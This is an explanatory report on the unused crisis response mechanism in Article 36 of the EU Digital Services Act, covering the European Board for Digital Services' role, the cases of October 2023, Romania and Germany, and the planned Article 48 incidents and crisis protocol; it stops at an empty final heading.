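# The European Board for Digital Services and the unused crisis response mechanism in Article 36 of the Digital Services Act

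## How does the crisis response mechanism work, and what does the Board decide?

The Digital Services Act (DSA), Regulation (EU) 2022/2065, is the European Union's law on the duties of online intermediaries, platforms and search engines. It applies to services such as social networks, online marketplaces, app stores and travel sites, and its rules cover areas including illegal content, advertising and the protection of minors, according to the European Commission's overview *The Digital Services Act*. Article 36 gives the Commission, the EU's executive, an emergency power called the crisis response mechanism. In a crisis, the Commission can order the largest services to assess whether they are adding to the danger and, if they are, to limit their contribution. It can do so only after the European Board for Digital Services, a group of national regulators, recommends it. The Commission is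 not known to have used this power.

The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, signed the DSA on 19 October 2022. According to the chronology of European Sources Online, it entered into force on 16 November 2022 and has applied to all online intermediaries in the EU since 17 February 2024. The EU's law database, EUR-Lex (2026), lists it as in force, and the correction published in March 2026 does not affect the English version.

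The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) places its strictest duties on services that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the Commission has designated as very large online platforms (VLOPs) or very large online search engines (VLOSEs). The Commission made the first designations in April 2023. Articles 34 and 35 require these services to assess the systemic risks they create at least once a year, including risks to elections, public debate, public security and public health, and to take reasonable measures against them. Article 36 adds to these permanent duties and covers only the very large services, so a smaller platform cannot receive a crisis order.

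### The Board and its votes

Each member state has a Digital Services Coordinator, the national authority responsible for supervising the DSA there. The coordinators make up the Board and send high-level officials to it. The Board has existed since 17 February 2024 (European Commission, *European Board for Digital Services*) and first met two days later. By April 2026 it had reached its 18th regular meeting, according to a Board press statement (European Board for Digital Services, 2026).

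The Board's members regulate quite different fields. Jaursch notes in *More than an advisory group*, an analysis of the Board's powers, that Austria and Ireland chose their media regulators as coordinators, Denmark its competition authority, Latvia its consumer protection authority, and Czechia and Romania their telecoms regulators. Few of these bodies ordinarily deal much with armed conflict or epidemics. The Board may invite outside experts and other national authorities, which would presumably be important in an emergency.

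The Commission chairs the Board, convenes its meetings, prepares the agenda and provides administrative and analytical support. The Board needs the Commission's consent to adopt its rules of procedure, but the Commission has no vote. Under Article 62(3), each member state has one vote, whatever its size, and the Board decides by simple majority, which means 14 votes if all 27 states take part. The Board must vote on a recommendation to open a crisis response within 48 hours of a request from its chair.

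The DSA describes the Board as an "independent advisory group", which is accurate for most of its work. Under Article 36, however, the Commission legally needs the Board's recommendation to adopt a crisis decision, so a no vote blocks it. Missing the 48-hour deadline seems to have the same effect, since the regulation sets no consequence for a late vote and does not count silence as approval.

The coordinators can block a crisis response but cannot start one by themselves. Article 36(1) provides that the Commission "may" adopt a decision once it has the Board's recommendation, so the Commission can still decline to act, although it must take "utmost account" of what the Board recommends. The text does not prevent the coordinators from raising the matter on their own initiative, but the Commission controls the agenda, and the 48-hour period starts only when the chair makes its request.

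In practice, the Commission can ask the Board for a recommendation whenever it likes and have an answer in two days. Jaursch regards the recommendation as an important guardrail, and also warns that the deadline should not lead to the Commission steamrolling the coordinators. The worry is reasonable, because the coordinators would be relying largely on a case the Commission had prepared, in a meeting it was chairing. But only the coordinators vote, and any who find the case weak can vote against it.

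### What counts as a crisis

Article 36(2) defines a crisis as "extraordinary circumstances" that "lead to a serious threat to public security or public health", either across the EU or in significant parts of it. The article does not provide for a separate declaration of a crisis or state of emergency. Instead, the Commission finds that the definition is met as part of its reasoning for an order to particular companies.

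Recital 91, one of the introductory paragraphs that explain the law but impose no duties, gives examples of crises: armed conflicts and acts of terrorism, including emerging ones; natural disasters such as earthquakes and hurricanes; and pandemics and other serious cross-border threats to health. The recital's wording is slightly looser than the article's, referring to circumstances that "can lead" to a serious threat rather than circumstances that "lead" to one. The Commission could act before the threat had taken shape under the recital's wording, but a provider contesting an order would no doubt point to the article, which is binding.

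All of these examples are events in the physical world. They do not include a wave of false information, and the definition does not mention elections or public debate. Article 34 lists civic discourse and electoral processes separately from public security among the things that a very large service must protect. A campaign that damaged an election would therefore arguably not be a crisis under Article 36 unless it also seriously threatened public security. It is also unclear how large a "significant part" of the EU has to be. One large member state might qualify, or several small ones, but no decision or judgment under the article has settled this.

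The DSA Observatory's *The DSA's crisis approach* (2023), a legal analysis of the final text, finds the definition too broad. The law does not specify when a threat becomes serious, and the threshold for action could be low in a period of overlapping crises (the analysis mentions climate change, Covid-19 and the war in Ukraine). That reading is fair, although the word "extraordinary" narrows the definition somewhat. How much it does so is for the Board, the Commission and ultimately the EU courts to decide.

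### What the Commission can order

Once it has the Board's recommendation, the Commission can issue a decision requiring one or more very large services to take one or more of three actions.

The provider may have to assess whether, how and to what extent the functioning and use of its service contribute significantly to the threat, or are likely to. It may have to identify and apply specific, effective and proportionate measures to prevent, eliminate or limit that contribution. It may also have to report to the Commission, by a set date or at regular intervals, on the assessment, the exact content of the measures, and their qualitative and quantitative impact.

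The order covers only the service's own contribution to the threat. During an epidemic, for example, a video platform might find that its recommender system (the software that selects what each user sees next) was promoting false cures to large audiences. The platform would have to address that problem, but not every false claim circulating about the disease.

The possible measures in recital 91 include adding content moderation staff and changing moderation processes, changing terms and conditions, algorithms or advertising systems, working more closely with trusted flaggers (organisations whose notices of illegal content get priority), and promoting trusted information. Article 36 also refers to the measures in Article 35, such as prominent markings on manipulated or generated images, audio and video, and to those in Article 48, which covers voluntary crisis protocols drawn up in advance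 with platforms.

Article 36(5) explicitly leaves the choice of measures to the provider, and this is probably the most important limit on the Commission's power. The Commission can require a platform to reduce its contribution to a threat, but it cannot order the platform to take down a particular video, demote a particular outlet or rewrite its ranking system in a particular way.

The actions the Commission requires must be "strictly necessary, justified and proportionate", judged by the gravity of the threat, the urgency, and the effects on the rights and legitimate interests of everyone concerned, including fundamental rights. The Commission must give the provider a reasonable period to put the measures in place. The required actions may last no longer than three months, and the Commission can extend them by up to three more, again only on the Board's recommendation. The natural reading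 is that six months is the maximum, though the article does not expressly bar a second extension or a new decision about the same crisis.

After adopting a decision, the Commission must without undue delay notify the provider, publish the decision, and inform the Board and invite its views. This sequence suggests that the coordinators vote on whether to act but don't necessarily approve the decision's wording. Because the Commission must publish the decision, it could not keep a crisis order secret for long.

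The Commission then monitors the measures, using the provider's reports and any further information it requests, and reports to the Board at least monthly. It must also report to the Parliament and the Council on the measures every year after adopting a decision, and in any event three months after the crisis ends.

The Board's involvement changes from step to step:

| Step | The Board's part | Provision |
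|---|---|---|
| Adopting the first decision | Its recommendation is required; it votes within 48 hours of the chair's request | Articles 36(1) and 62(3) |
| After adoption | It receives the decision and can submit views | Article 36(4) |
| Monitoring | It receives a report from the Commission at least monthly | Article 36(7) |
| Ordering a provider to review its measures | The Commission must consult it but does not need its approval | Article 36(7) |
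| Extending, revoking or otherwise amending the decision | Its recommendation is required | Article 36(8) |

Oddly, the wording of Article 36(8) means that the Commission needs the Board even to revoke a crisis decision before it expires (last row). The 48-hour rule refers only to recommendations under Article 36(1), so it is not entirely clear that the Board would have to vote as fast on an extension or a revocation. Article 36(9) gives some support for the faster deadline, because it also applies paragraphs 1 to 6 to amendments.

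### When a provider's measures fall short

Suppose a platform responds to an order by adding a banner that links to official advice but doesn't change its recommender system. What can the Commission do if it thinks this is far from enough?

Under Article 36(6), either the Commission or the provider can initiate a dialogue about whether the measures are effective and proportionate. If that fails, the Commission can consult the Board and adopt a second decision requiring the provider to review its choice of measures or how it applies them. Even then, Article 36(5) leaves the choice with the provider. The DSA Observatory points out that, on a literal reading, a platform could carry out the review, conclude that its banner was fine, and change nothing. It expects that the Commission would in practice steer the outcome through monitoring and dialogue, but adds that no one can know until a case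 arises.

The Commission could also argue that, because Article 36(1) requires "effective" measures, a provider that knowingly keeps an ineffective one may be in breach of the original order, whether or not there is a review. No court has ruled on this. The Commission has a much stronger case against a provider that ignores an order, files no report, or takes no measures.

The DSA's general enforcement rules apply in such cases. The Commission alone enforces the part of the law that contains Article 36. If it finds that a provider has intentionally or negligently broken the rules, it can adopt a non-compliance decision and impose a fine of up to 6% of the provider's total worldwide annual turnover in the preceding financial year. It can also impose a separate fine of up to 1% for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to its formal requests for information.

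These procedures are slow compared with a crisis order. The Commission must first send the provider its preliminary findings and take account of the Board's views on them. After a non-compliance decision, the provider draws up an action plan, the Board has a month to give an opinion on it, and the Commission has another month to decide whether the plan is sufficient. An order limited to three months could easily expire before the Commission imposed a fine. The fine works as a deterrent but would do little to change a platform's behaviour early in an emergency. Article 70 provides a faster option by letting the Commission order interim measures in proceedings that may lead to a non-compliance decision, where there is an urgent risk of serious damage to users and a prima facie infringement.

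### How the article entered the law

Article 36 was not in the Commission's original proposal or in the negotiating positions of the Parliament and the Council. It dates from the weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, when negotiations were far along. In early March the EU banned the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik from broadcasting on its territory. At a negotiating session on 15 March, the Commission promised to look for gaps in the draft. The next day Thierry Breton, then the commissioner for the internal market, told members of the Parliament that the war had "changed things" and that the law might need stronger measures for exceptional crises, according to Agence Europe's report of the hearing. The European Parliament's *Digital Services Act (DSA)* (2022) quotes remarks by Christel Schaldemose, who led the negotiations for the Parliament, linking the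 law to both the pandemic and the invasion.

The Commission presented its idea to the member states on 22 March. According to *DSA* (Bertuzzi, 2022), a news report based on the presentation, the Commission saw the "anticipatory or voluntary nature" of the draft's measures as its "main vulnerability". Platforms would assess their risks once a year and could join voluntary protocols for the kinds of crisis they expected. A platform that had complied with everything might still be unprepared for an event nobody had foreseen, and the Commission wanted a trigger for that situation. At this stage, it defined a crisis as an "objective risk of serious prejudice" to health or security, either across the EU or in large parts of it, and it would decide for itself whether a crisis existed.

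Digital rights groups objected to the proposal. On 12 April, European Digital Rights (EDRi), a Brussels-based network, and other organisations published a statement, *New crisis response mechanism and other last minute additions to the DSA* (2022), which called the proposal an overly broad power for the Commission to "unilaterally declare an EU-wide state of emergency". Eventually 38 groups backed the statement, according to EDRi's *A new crisis response mechanism for the DSA*. The DSA Human Rights Alliance's *Don't compromise on the protection of fundamental rights in the ongoing negotiations* (2022), from a coalition of 27 organisations, supported decisive EU action during the war but objected to the same power, the undefined measures and the lack of an end date. In comments published in the Centre for European Reform's *EU on cusp of deal to force tech giants to tackle disinformation*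 (2022), Zach Meyers warned that large-scale removals on the big platforms would push users towards smaller ones.

The negotiators reached a provisional agreement on the whole law on 23 April, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital Services Act* (2022). By then they had made two important changes to the mechanism, adding the Board's recommendation and the three-month limit. Access Now, one of the groups in the alliance, acknowledged both changes in its reaction, *The EU must hold VLOPs accountable*, but still called the mechanism "incredibly alarming".

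Article 36 partly meets EDRi's demands. The time limit largely answers the complaint that restrictions could become quasi-permanent, although the Parliament did not get the power to review it that EDRi had wanted. The Board's role means that the Commission can no longer act alone. But EDRi had called for scrutiny by the Parliament and regular assessments by an independent judicial body, and the check comes instead from a majority of national regulators. The Parliament receives reports only afterwards, and the Commission needs no judge's approval to adopt a decision, though a provider can challenge it before the EU courts.

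The definition of a crisis hardly changed. EDRi wanted to confine it to threats capable of seriously destabilising the EU's fundamental constitutional, political, economic or social structures, wording it took from the case law of the EU's Court of Justice. That would have required a more severe threat, but it would also have covered attacks on political institutions more clearly than the Act's phrase "public security or public health" does.

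The Commission must publish its decision, but it has no duty to publish its dialogue with the provider, in which the two sides would work out what the platform does. EDRi had singled out that dialogue. Because the provider chooses the measures, the public might learn rather little from the published decision about what had changed on the platform, at least until the Commission reported to the Parliament and the Council.

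EDRi also doubted that the EU needed the power. It argued that very large platforms can usually spot an emerging crisis early and respond under their own terms of service, and that the draft DSA already required them to identify and reduce such risks. The Commission based its case on the assumption that some emergencies would catch even a compliant platform unprepared. The final text did not settle the disagreement. Under Recital 91, the standing duties remain fully enforceable during a crisis, so the Commission can always try those first without a Board vote.

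## Why has the mechanism never been used?

The Commission does not appear to have said outright that it has never used Article 36, but there is strong indirect evidence that it has not. The Commission would have had to publish any crisis decision, and none has appeared.

Officials have also treated the mechanism as a power for future use. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for tech sovereignty, security and democracy, wrote to a member of the European Parliament that it was available "should the threshold for a crisis be met" (*Concerns about potential foreign interference and algorithm transparency in Germany*, 2025). *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) lists a fine, binding commitments and several new investigations between November 2025 and February 2026, but no crisis decision.

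It is less certain whether the Commission has ever asked the Board for a recommendation. No request is known, but the Commission is only required to publish decisions, so there might be no public record of a request that the coordinators voted down or that the Commission dropped after informally consulting them.

### October 2023: a crisis before the Board existed

After Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, violent images and illegal messages about the conflict spread on the main platforms. The DSA had been enforceable against the first very large services since the end of August (Lacourt, 2023, *European Commission recommendations to accelerate DSA governance*). The Board did not exist until the following February, so for almost six months the Commission could enforce the systemic risk duties against these companies but had no Board to recommend a crisis response.

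In *Crisis response mechanism and so-called trusted flaggers*, a written question of 8 November, Tom Vandenkendelaere (2023), a centre-right member of the Parliament, concluded that the mechanism "cannot be activated" without a Board. He asked what the Commission was doing about the content instead, and on what legal basis.

The attack was a plausible but uncertain case for Article 36. The DSA gives terrorism and armed conflict as examples of a crisis, but the attack took place outside the EU, and the Commission would have had to show that it seriously threatened security inside the EU.

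Instead of using the mechanism, the Commission issued a non-binding text to the member states, *Commission Recommendation (EU) 2023/2425*, on 20 October 2023. At that point fewer than 10% of member states, or at most two, had formally appointed a Digital Services Coordinator. The Commission encouraged the others to name an independent authority or a high-level official, and to join an informal network of future coordinators.

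When an incident occurred, the network was to meet regularly. Its members would share national authorities' findings on illegal content and its amplification, along with methods and technical tools, and propose a framework for follow-up. The Commission also encouraged member states to gather evidence and pass it on, so that the Commission could use its own powers against the platforms.

This arrangement was easier to set in motion than Article 36. The Commission could convene the network on its own initiative or on the recommendation of a single member. The trigger was also wider. It covered incidents with a clear risk of "intimidating groups of population and destabilising political and social structures", of which threats to public security or public health were only one kind. The Commission listed electoral processes among the examples. However, the network had no power over platforms,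 and the Commission stated that the Recommendation neither replaced nor supplemented the DSA's enforcement rules. The Recommendation expired on 17 February 2024, the day the Board came into being.

The Commission relied on its ordinary powers for binding action. On 18 December 2023 it opened formal proceedings against X, covering subjects including illegal hate speech and terrorist content, as Virkkunen recounts in her letter.

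### The Romanian election of 2024

The Board had been at work for nine months when Romania held the first round of its presidential election. Călin Georgescu, an independent nationalist, went from fringe candidate to frontrunner, and Romanian intelligence findings, later declassified, pointed to a Russian influence operation on social media in his favour. Albert (2024), in *TikTok and the Romanian elections*, traces how quickly the Commission escalated its action against TikTok:

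| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 November 2024 | Romanians vote in the first round |
| 29 November | The Commission sends TikTok a formal request for information |
| 5 December | The Commission orders TikTok to preserve data |
| 6 December | The Board holds an ad hoc meeting; Romania's constitutional court annuls the first round |
| 17 December | The Commission opens formal proceedings against TikTok |

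The retention order covered national elections in the EU between 24 November 2024 and 31 March 2025. The European Commission (2024) stressed when announcing it that it had "no position" on whether TikTok had broken the law. It called a Board meeting for the next day, partly to discuss signs that accounts in other member states had targeted the Romanian diaspora. It also took the evidence to an informal Cyber Crisis Task Force.

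At the Board's meeting, the coordinators, the Commission and observers discussed TikTok's obligations, according to the European Commission's published account, *Ad hoc Meeting of the European Board for Digital Services* (2024). The Commission reported that it had also sent an urgent information request, reminded TikTok that its moderation and amplification policies had to comply with the DSA, and pointed to its own election guidelines. The account does not mention Article 36 or a recommendation. The Board could evidently assemble within a day, so the difficulty of convening 27 regulators does not explain why the Commission did not use the mechanism.

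Even if the Board had voted immediately for a crisis order, TikTok would have had about two days to assess and change its service before the run-off due on 8 December, and Article 36 entitles a provider to a reasonable period. An order would also have missed part of the operation. Albert cites research showing that organisers used Telegram as a command hub, sending material to thousands of volunteers with instructions to personalise it before posting. Telegram was not a designated very large service, so the Commission could not have addressed an order to it.

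A crisis order would still have had two advantages over the measures the Commission took. It could have covered several companies at once, whereas the Commission proceeded only against TikTok. Albert points to evidence of similar campaigns on Meta's platforms and through Google's advertising system. An order also doesn't depend on a suspected infringement. On 5 December the Commission was not yet ready to allege one, and an order was probably its only binding way to demand changes from TikTok without doing so.

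Albert thought it premature to say that the DSA had failed in Romania, but 21 Romanian civil society organisations were harsher. On 26 November, they criticised the Commission and the Romanian coordinator, ANCOM, for not engaging proactively or openly with the platforms at a critical moment. The Commission's investigation into TikTok was still open in January 2026, according to Romania Insider's *European Commission still investigating TikTok’s interference in Romania’s cancelled 2024 elections* (2026). Dan Barna, a Romanian member of the Parliament, complained that the disinformation had already had its effect and called for "rapid response mechanisms, not post-factum findings". In the quoted remarks, he did not mention that the DSA already has such a mechanism.

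### Elon Musk and the German election

A few weeks later, a member of the European Parliament did raise Article 36 by name. Before Germany's federal election of February 2025, Elon Musk, the owner of X, endorsed the far-right party AfD and announced a livestream with its leader, Alice Weidel. On 4 January Damian Boeselager, a German member who sits with the Greens, wrote to Virkkunen about indications that X's code contained a multiplier boosting Musk's own posts. He asked whether such a multiplier, if the Commission found one, would be a severe risk of foreign interference and so potentially a threat "triggering a crisis response under Article 36". European Interest's *Green MEP calls on Commission to investigate Elon Musk’s attempt to influence* quotes the letter.

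Virkkunen replied on 14 January that Musk was entitled to his opinions and that the DSA governed how a platform's design and algorithms amplified them. Most of her letter concerned the already open investigation of X. She then restated the legal conditions for the crisis mechanism, but did not say whether the situation in Germany met them.

A week later, members of the Parliament pressed her for faster and stronger action on X and Meta, and she defended the Commission's enforcement of the platform rules (Kroet, 2025).

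### Which explanations fit the cases

Virkkunen's letter comes closest to an official explanation, but it gives general conditions and doesn't explain any particular decision, so any more specific explanation is inference.

The Board's late start explains why the mechanism was not used in October 2023, but not why it has gone unused since. The Commission acknowledged at the time that the absence of the Board and coordinators complicated its enforcement, although only Vandenkendelaere applied the point to Article 36. Tech Policy Press' *The EU's Online Safety Moonshot Is Losing Altitude* reports that Poland, Czechia and even France were slow to pass the laws that would empower their coordinators, and some governments were still behind after the deadline. The Board began meeting anyway, and in December 2024 it met at a day's notice.

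The threshold is a better explanation for Romania and Germany. Both cases were about elections, which the definition of a crisis does not mention. In Romania, the Commission could have argued that a covert Russian operation to choose a president also threatened public security. It would then have had to show that Romania, with about 4% of the EU's population, was a significant part of the EU, or build a case on the accounts in other countries. Germany's size would have been less of a problem, but the alleged threat was a company owner promoting his own lawful opinions, and nobody had proved that the multiplier existed. Virkkunen put the threshold first among her conditions, so officials regard it as a real obstacle, but they have not said that it decided either case.

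The Commission also used other tools. In a written answer, *Parliamentary question*, Virkkunen described the Commission's enforcement as "swift and decisive" and listed formal proceedings, information requests, data retention orders and regulatory dialogues. She was not explaining why the Commission had not used Article 36. But a crisis order must be strictly necessary, which is difficult to argue while less drastic tools remain untried.

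Of these substitutes, information requests and retention orders are quick, but they only secure evidence. Formal proceedings can change a platform's behaviour, though usually after a long wait. The Commission opened its case against X in December 2023 and fined the company €120 million in December 2025, in the first non-compliance decision under the DSA. By comparison, a crisis order can initially last no more than three months.

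Interim measures can be much faster, and sometimes the threat of them is enough. In April 2024 the Commission opened proceedings over a TikTok Lite scheme that rewarded users for watching videos, and announced that it intended to suspend the scheme by interim measures. TikTok suspended it within days. Covert election campaigning through a recommender system is much harder to isolate than a single feature that the company can switch off, and in the Romanian case the Commission would first have needed a prima facie finding of an infringement.

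Another inference is that an order would add too little to be worth the trouble. The DSA Observatory described the crisis provisions as "effort obligations" rather than hard ones. The Commission may have seen little reason to ask 27 regulators for a vote on making TikTok choose some measures when the law already required it to do so. This reasoning probably understates the value of Article 36 a little, since an order also sets dates for reports, makes the demand public and needs no suspected infringement. No official is known to have given weak effect as a reason for not using the mechanism.

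The last explanation is that using an emergency power over online speech is politically awkward for the Commission. It saw the likely reaction in August 2024, when Thierry Breton, then still the responsible commissioner, wrote to X about far-right riots in Britain and Musk's forthcoming live interview with Donald Trump, who was running for president. The letter had no binding force, but critics in the United States called it meddling in the election. Groups that support the DSA also objected. In ARTICLE 19's *Civil society statement* (2024), they accepted that X had to deal with systemic risks but told Breton to stop politicising the law.

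The pressure has since grown. Scott (2025), in *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks*, reports that the US government publicly likens the DSA to censorship and that the Commission also faces a drive for deregulation within the EU. By February 2026 the Commission was "tirelessly repeating" that the DSA is not a censorship tool, according to Agence Europe's *In Europe, DSA has been used past 2 years*. A public order to American companies under the crisis response mechanism would make that position harder to defend. The DSA Observatory's *Waiting for the DSA’s Big Enforcement Moment* (2025) treats geopolitics as one factor in the Commission's enforcement decisions generally, but this is a scholarly judgement that officials have not confirmed for Article 36.

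The cases only partly support the political explanation. It does not apply to October 2023, when the Commission had no Board to ask. In Romania, a quarrel with Washington over American firms was a less direct concern because the obvious addressee was TikTok, which had a Chinese parent company. The explanation fits the German case best, because the platform's American owner was close to the incoming president.

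US pressure has not stopped ordinary enforcement either. The Commission fined X and then, in January 2026, opened a new investigation into risks from X's AI tool Grok. It has also obtained commitments from Meta on reporting illegal content and contesting moderation decisions (European Commission, *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*). Scott and Jahangir (2026) wrote in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* that enforcement was "in full swing" on 1 December 2026. According to Pingen, however, the fine on X concerned a misleading verification badge, an inadequate advertising archive and researchers' access to data. None of these required the Commission to connect a platform's handling of speech with a threat to public security. The Commission may be willing to confront American companies but prefer to do so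 on grounds like these.

### Restraint, or a power too awkward to use

The mechanism's lack of use may simply mean that the safeguards are working. In 2022 Access Now and other groups invoked the case law of the European Court of Human Rights, under which a crisis must be so exceptional that regular measures are "plainly inadequate". By that test, the Commission was right to try its ordinary tools first in Romania and Germany, even if they were slow. Some feared emergencies also did not happen. *Strengthening Resilience* (Bressanelli and Bernardi, 2025) reports that the Commission detected no large-scale disinformation incident during the voting days of the 2024 European elections. Before those elections the EU had activated its general political crisis arrangements, but only for sharing information. Emergency powers that governments use often tend to become routine, and the people who drafted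 Article 36 during a war would presumably not be troubled that it has gone unused for a few years.

A less favourable explanation is that the mechanism is poorly suited to the emergencies that have come up. The two cases since the Board began work concerned elections, which the definition of a crisis covers least clearly. In Romania, the evidence emerged so late that even a two-day procedure would have been too slow for the run-off, and the mechanism would not have covered one of the important services. The Commission has since begun preparing a separate protocol with the Board for large-scale or cross-border information manipulation. This suggests that it does not think Article 36 and the ordinary tools already cover such incidents well.

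Russia's war against Ukraine, which prompted Article 36, fits neither reading well. The war was still going on when the Board first met in February 2024, yet the Commission is not known to have sought a recommendation. A defender of the mechanism could answer that after two years the war was no longer the kind of surprise the Commission had wanted the power for, and that platforms should have been addressing it in their annual risk assessments. That answer is fair, but it limits Article 36 to the early weeks of an emergency and to threats that platforms were not already obliged to address.

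On balance, restraint explains the German case well, while the Romanian case shows more of the mechanism's awkwardness. Neither case combined a clear physical emergency of the kind listed in the law, a Board already in place, and platforms plainly making matters worse. Until the Commission faces such a case, its inaction is weak evidence of whether it would be willing to use the power in one. The Commission opened a call for evidence for its evaluation of the DSA on 4 December 2026. The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on Digital Services Act* highlights provisions including complaint handling, dispute settlement and codes of conduct, but not Article 36. The list is not exhaustive, and respondents have until 22 January 2027 to raise Article 36 themselves.

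## What is the incidents and crisis protocol, and how far has it got?

The protocol comes from the European Democracy Shield, which the Commission and the EU's High Representative for foreign affairs presented on 12 November 2025. The Shield is a policy communication on foreign interference, elections and the media. It sets out what the Commission plans to do and creates no duties for platforms or governments.

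The European Commission's *European Democracy Shield* (2025) covers the planned protocol in a single paragraph. The Commission will prepare a "DSA incidents and crisis protocol" with the Board to "prevent and address major incidents and interference in the information environment". The protocol should help the relevant authorities coordinate, and ensure swift reactions to large-scale and potentially transnational information operations. The paragraph does not define an incident, set a deadline or describe what platforms would do.

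The protocol is supposed to work alongside other crisis arrangements, notably the Cybersecurity Blueprint, the EU's plan for managing large cyber incidents. (The footnote on the Blueprint instead cites the DSA's rules on access to platform data, apparently by mistake.) The Council of the European Union's *Council Recommendation on an EU blueprint for cyber crisis management* (2025), the current version of the plan, is non-binding. The link is practical because information operations are often part of wider campaigns that include hacking. In December 2024 the Commission took its evidence on the Romanian election to both the Board and a cyber crisis task force. A protocol could settle in advance who informs whom.

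The Shield also created the European Centre for Democratic Resilience, which it says may support exchanges between these mechanisms. The Centre is mainly a hub where EU institutions and member states share information about disinformation and about foreign information manipulation and interference (FIMI). FIMI is the EU's term for coordinated, intentional and manipulative activity by foreign actors or their proxies that threatens values, procedures and political processes. Member states take part voluntarily. The Centre could also advise on common procedures, protocols and joint exercises, and it has a platform for researchers, fact-checkers and civil society groups. *MEPs do not want EU anti-disinformation body to be purely 'symbolic'*, in The Brussels Times, reports that the Centre opened in February 2026. The Shield's description of the Centre mentions no power to activate the protocol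 or to instruct a platform.

### What Article 48 allows

A footnote to the announcement states that Article 48 of the DSA provides "a specific procedure for the establishment of such a protocol", and does not mention Article 36. The Commission therefore seems to intend a voluntary plan agreed in advance rather than a new way of issuing crisis orders.

Under Article 48, the Board may recommend that the Commission start drawing up voluntary crisis protocols. The Commission then encourages very large platforms and search engines to help write, test and apply them, and can bring in smaller ones where appropriate. It involves national authorities as appropriate, and may also invite EU agencies to take part and civil society organisations to help with the drafting.

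The Commission must aim to include at least one of three measures in a crisis protocol. Platforms can prominently display information about the crisis from national authorities, the EU or other reliable bodies. They can name a contact point for crisis management. They can shift resources towards existing duties, such as handling notices of illegal content, dealing with users' complaints and reducing systemic risks.

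A protocol should also define the emergency it is for and what it is meant to achieve. It should set out each participant's role, the procedure for activating it, and a way of deciding how long the measures last, which must be no longer than necessary. It should contain safeguards for fundamental rights, especially freedom of expression and non-discrimination, and a process for reporting publicly on the measures once the crisis is over. The Commission is only required to "aim to ensure" that a protocol covers these points, but it must ask the participants to revise a protocol that proves ineffective or protects rights badly.

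| | Article 36 | Article 48 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Binding decision, with fines for non-compliance | Voluntary |
| Timing | Ordered during a crisis | Prepared and tested beforehand, then activated |
| Who starts it | The Commission, if the Board recommends it | The Commission; the Board may recommend it |
| Services covered | Designated very large services | Very large services and, where appropriate, smaller ones |
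| Threshold | Extraordinary circumstances that lead to a serious threat to public security or public health in the EU or significant parts of it | Extraordinary circumstances affecting public security or public health |
| Duration | Three months, with an extension of up to three more | Decided under the protocol, and limited to what is necessary |

Two of these differences would have mattered in Romania. A crisis order could not apply to Telegram, but the Commission could have invited it to join a protocol, which Telegram could have refused. Article 48 also sets a slightly lower threshold. It does not require a "serious threat" or that the affected area be a significant part of the EU, so a covert operation in one medium-sized country would qualify more easily.

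It is arguable whether the Commission needs a formal recommendation from the Board before it starts. Article 48 describes only that route, but recital 108 states simply that the Commission may initiate a protocol. The Shield's paragraph does not mention a recommendation. The question may never matter much, because the Board is helping to prepare the text.

### Does the law cover "incidents"?

The protocol's name covers more than its apparent legal basis does. Article 48 confines crisis protocols "strictly" to extraordinary circumstances affecting public security or public health. An incident is presumably something less serious, since the Commission uses both words. For example, a network of fake accounts that spreads a false story for a week before a regional election may well be an incident, but is hard to describe as an extraordinary circumstance affecting public security.

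Recital 108 helps the Commission somewhat, because it gives the rapid spread of illegal content or disinformation through online platforms as an example of when a protocol may be useful. A protocol can therefore clearly cover an information operation. But a recital cannot remove a limit in the article, so the operation would still have to affect security or health.

"Incidents" may be the early stage of a possible crisis. Article 48 expressly covers preparation and testing, and a protocol could reasonably require participants to share warnings about smaller events so that they notice when one is growing. If so, the platforms would exchange information during an incident and take the agreed crisis measures only if it met the threshold for a crisis.

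The part on incidents could instead have a legal basis other than Article 48. If it only sets out how authorities inform each other, it hardly needs a special basis, because the Board already exists to help the coordinators and the Commission cooperate. The Commission could also issue it as a non-binding recommendation, like the one of October 2023, which was not limited to threats to public security or health.

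Measures by platforms are more difficult, but the DSA offers other routes to them. Article 35 allows the Commission to issue guidelines on how very large services should reduce particular systemic risks. Its 2024 election guidelines already recommend that these services have an incident response mechanism during an electoral period. Codes of conduct under Article 45 do not depend on a crisis either, and the Code of Conduct on Disinformation contains commitments from platforms.

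The Shield's description, "coordination among relevant authorities", best fits an arrangement between authorities, and Pingen summarises the purpose in almost the same way. But Article 48 is mostly about what platforms agree to do. A protocol with two levels would reconcile the texts, with authorities coordinating on incidents and platforms making commitments for crises. This is an inference from the texts, and the Commission has not published any such design.

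The legal question might never reach a court, because a company that thinks a voluntary protocol goes too far can stay out of it, and a document that imposes no obligations would be difficult to challenge. The limit in Article 48 is more likely to matter during negotiations over the text, when a coordinator or a platform could cite it to resist commitments for lesser events.

### Progress up to December 2026

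The European Board for Digital Services' *Annual Work Plan Q4/2025 to Q4/2026*, which covers the year after the Shield, deals with the subject only in general terms. The Board committed to keep working on "incident response coordination", contribute to crisis preparedness and help put the Shield into practice. It also offered to help national coordinators set up their own incident response protocols, but the plan does not name a protocol at EU level. The plan divides the related work between two of the Board's eight working groups. One deals with incident and threat response and has the Dutch coordinator as vice-chair, and the other deals with foreign manipulation and the Shield and has the Slovak coordinator as vice-chair.

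The press statement on the Board's meeting of 15 April 2026 does not mention the protocol either. It covers the protection of minors, the Board's working methods and recent enforcement.

The European Board for Digital Services reported that it had discussed the protocol's development at its 21st meeting, on 19 November 2026, a year and a week after the Shield came out. It did not describe the protocol's contents or say when it would be finished. In the same statement, the Board said it expected the Commission to adopt revised election guidelines before the end of the year. Those guidelines had already gone out for a targeted consultation, so they were much further along than the protocol.

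The protocol's name is not yet fully settled. The introduction to the November statement refers to a "crisis and incident protocol", and a later paragraph to a "DSA incidents protocol". The shorter name may just be shorthand. If the Board has moved towards a protocol for incidents alone, Article 48 would be a weaker basis for it.

The Board also adopted its 2027 work plan at that meeting and kept trust in the information space as one of three thematic priorities. No draft of the protocol is known to be public, so it remains unknown which companies would take part, what would activate the protocol and who would decide. Its usefulness depends mostly on these points.

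### The case for coordination, and the complaint that it is too soft

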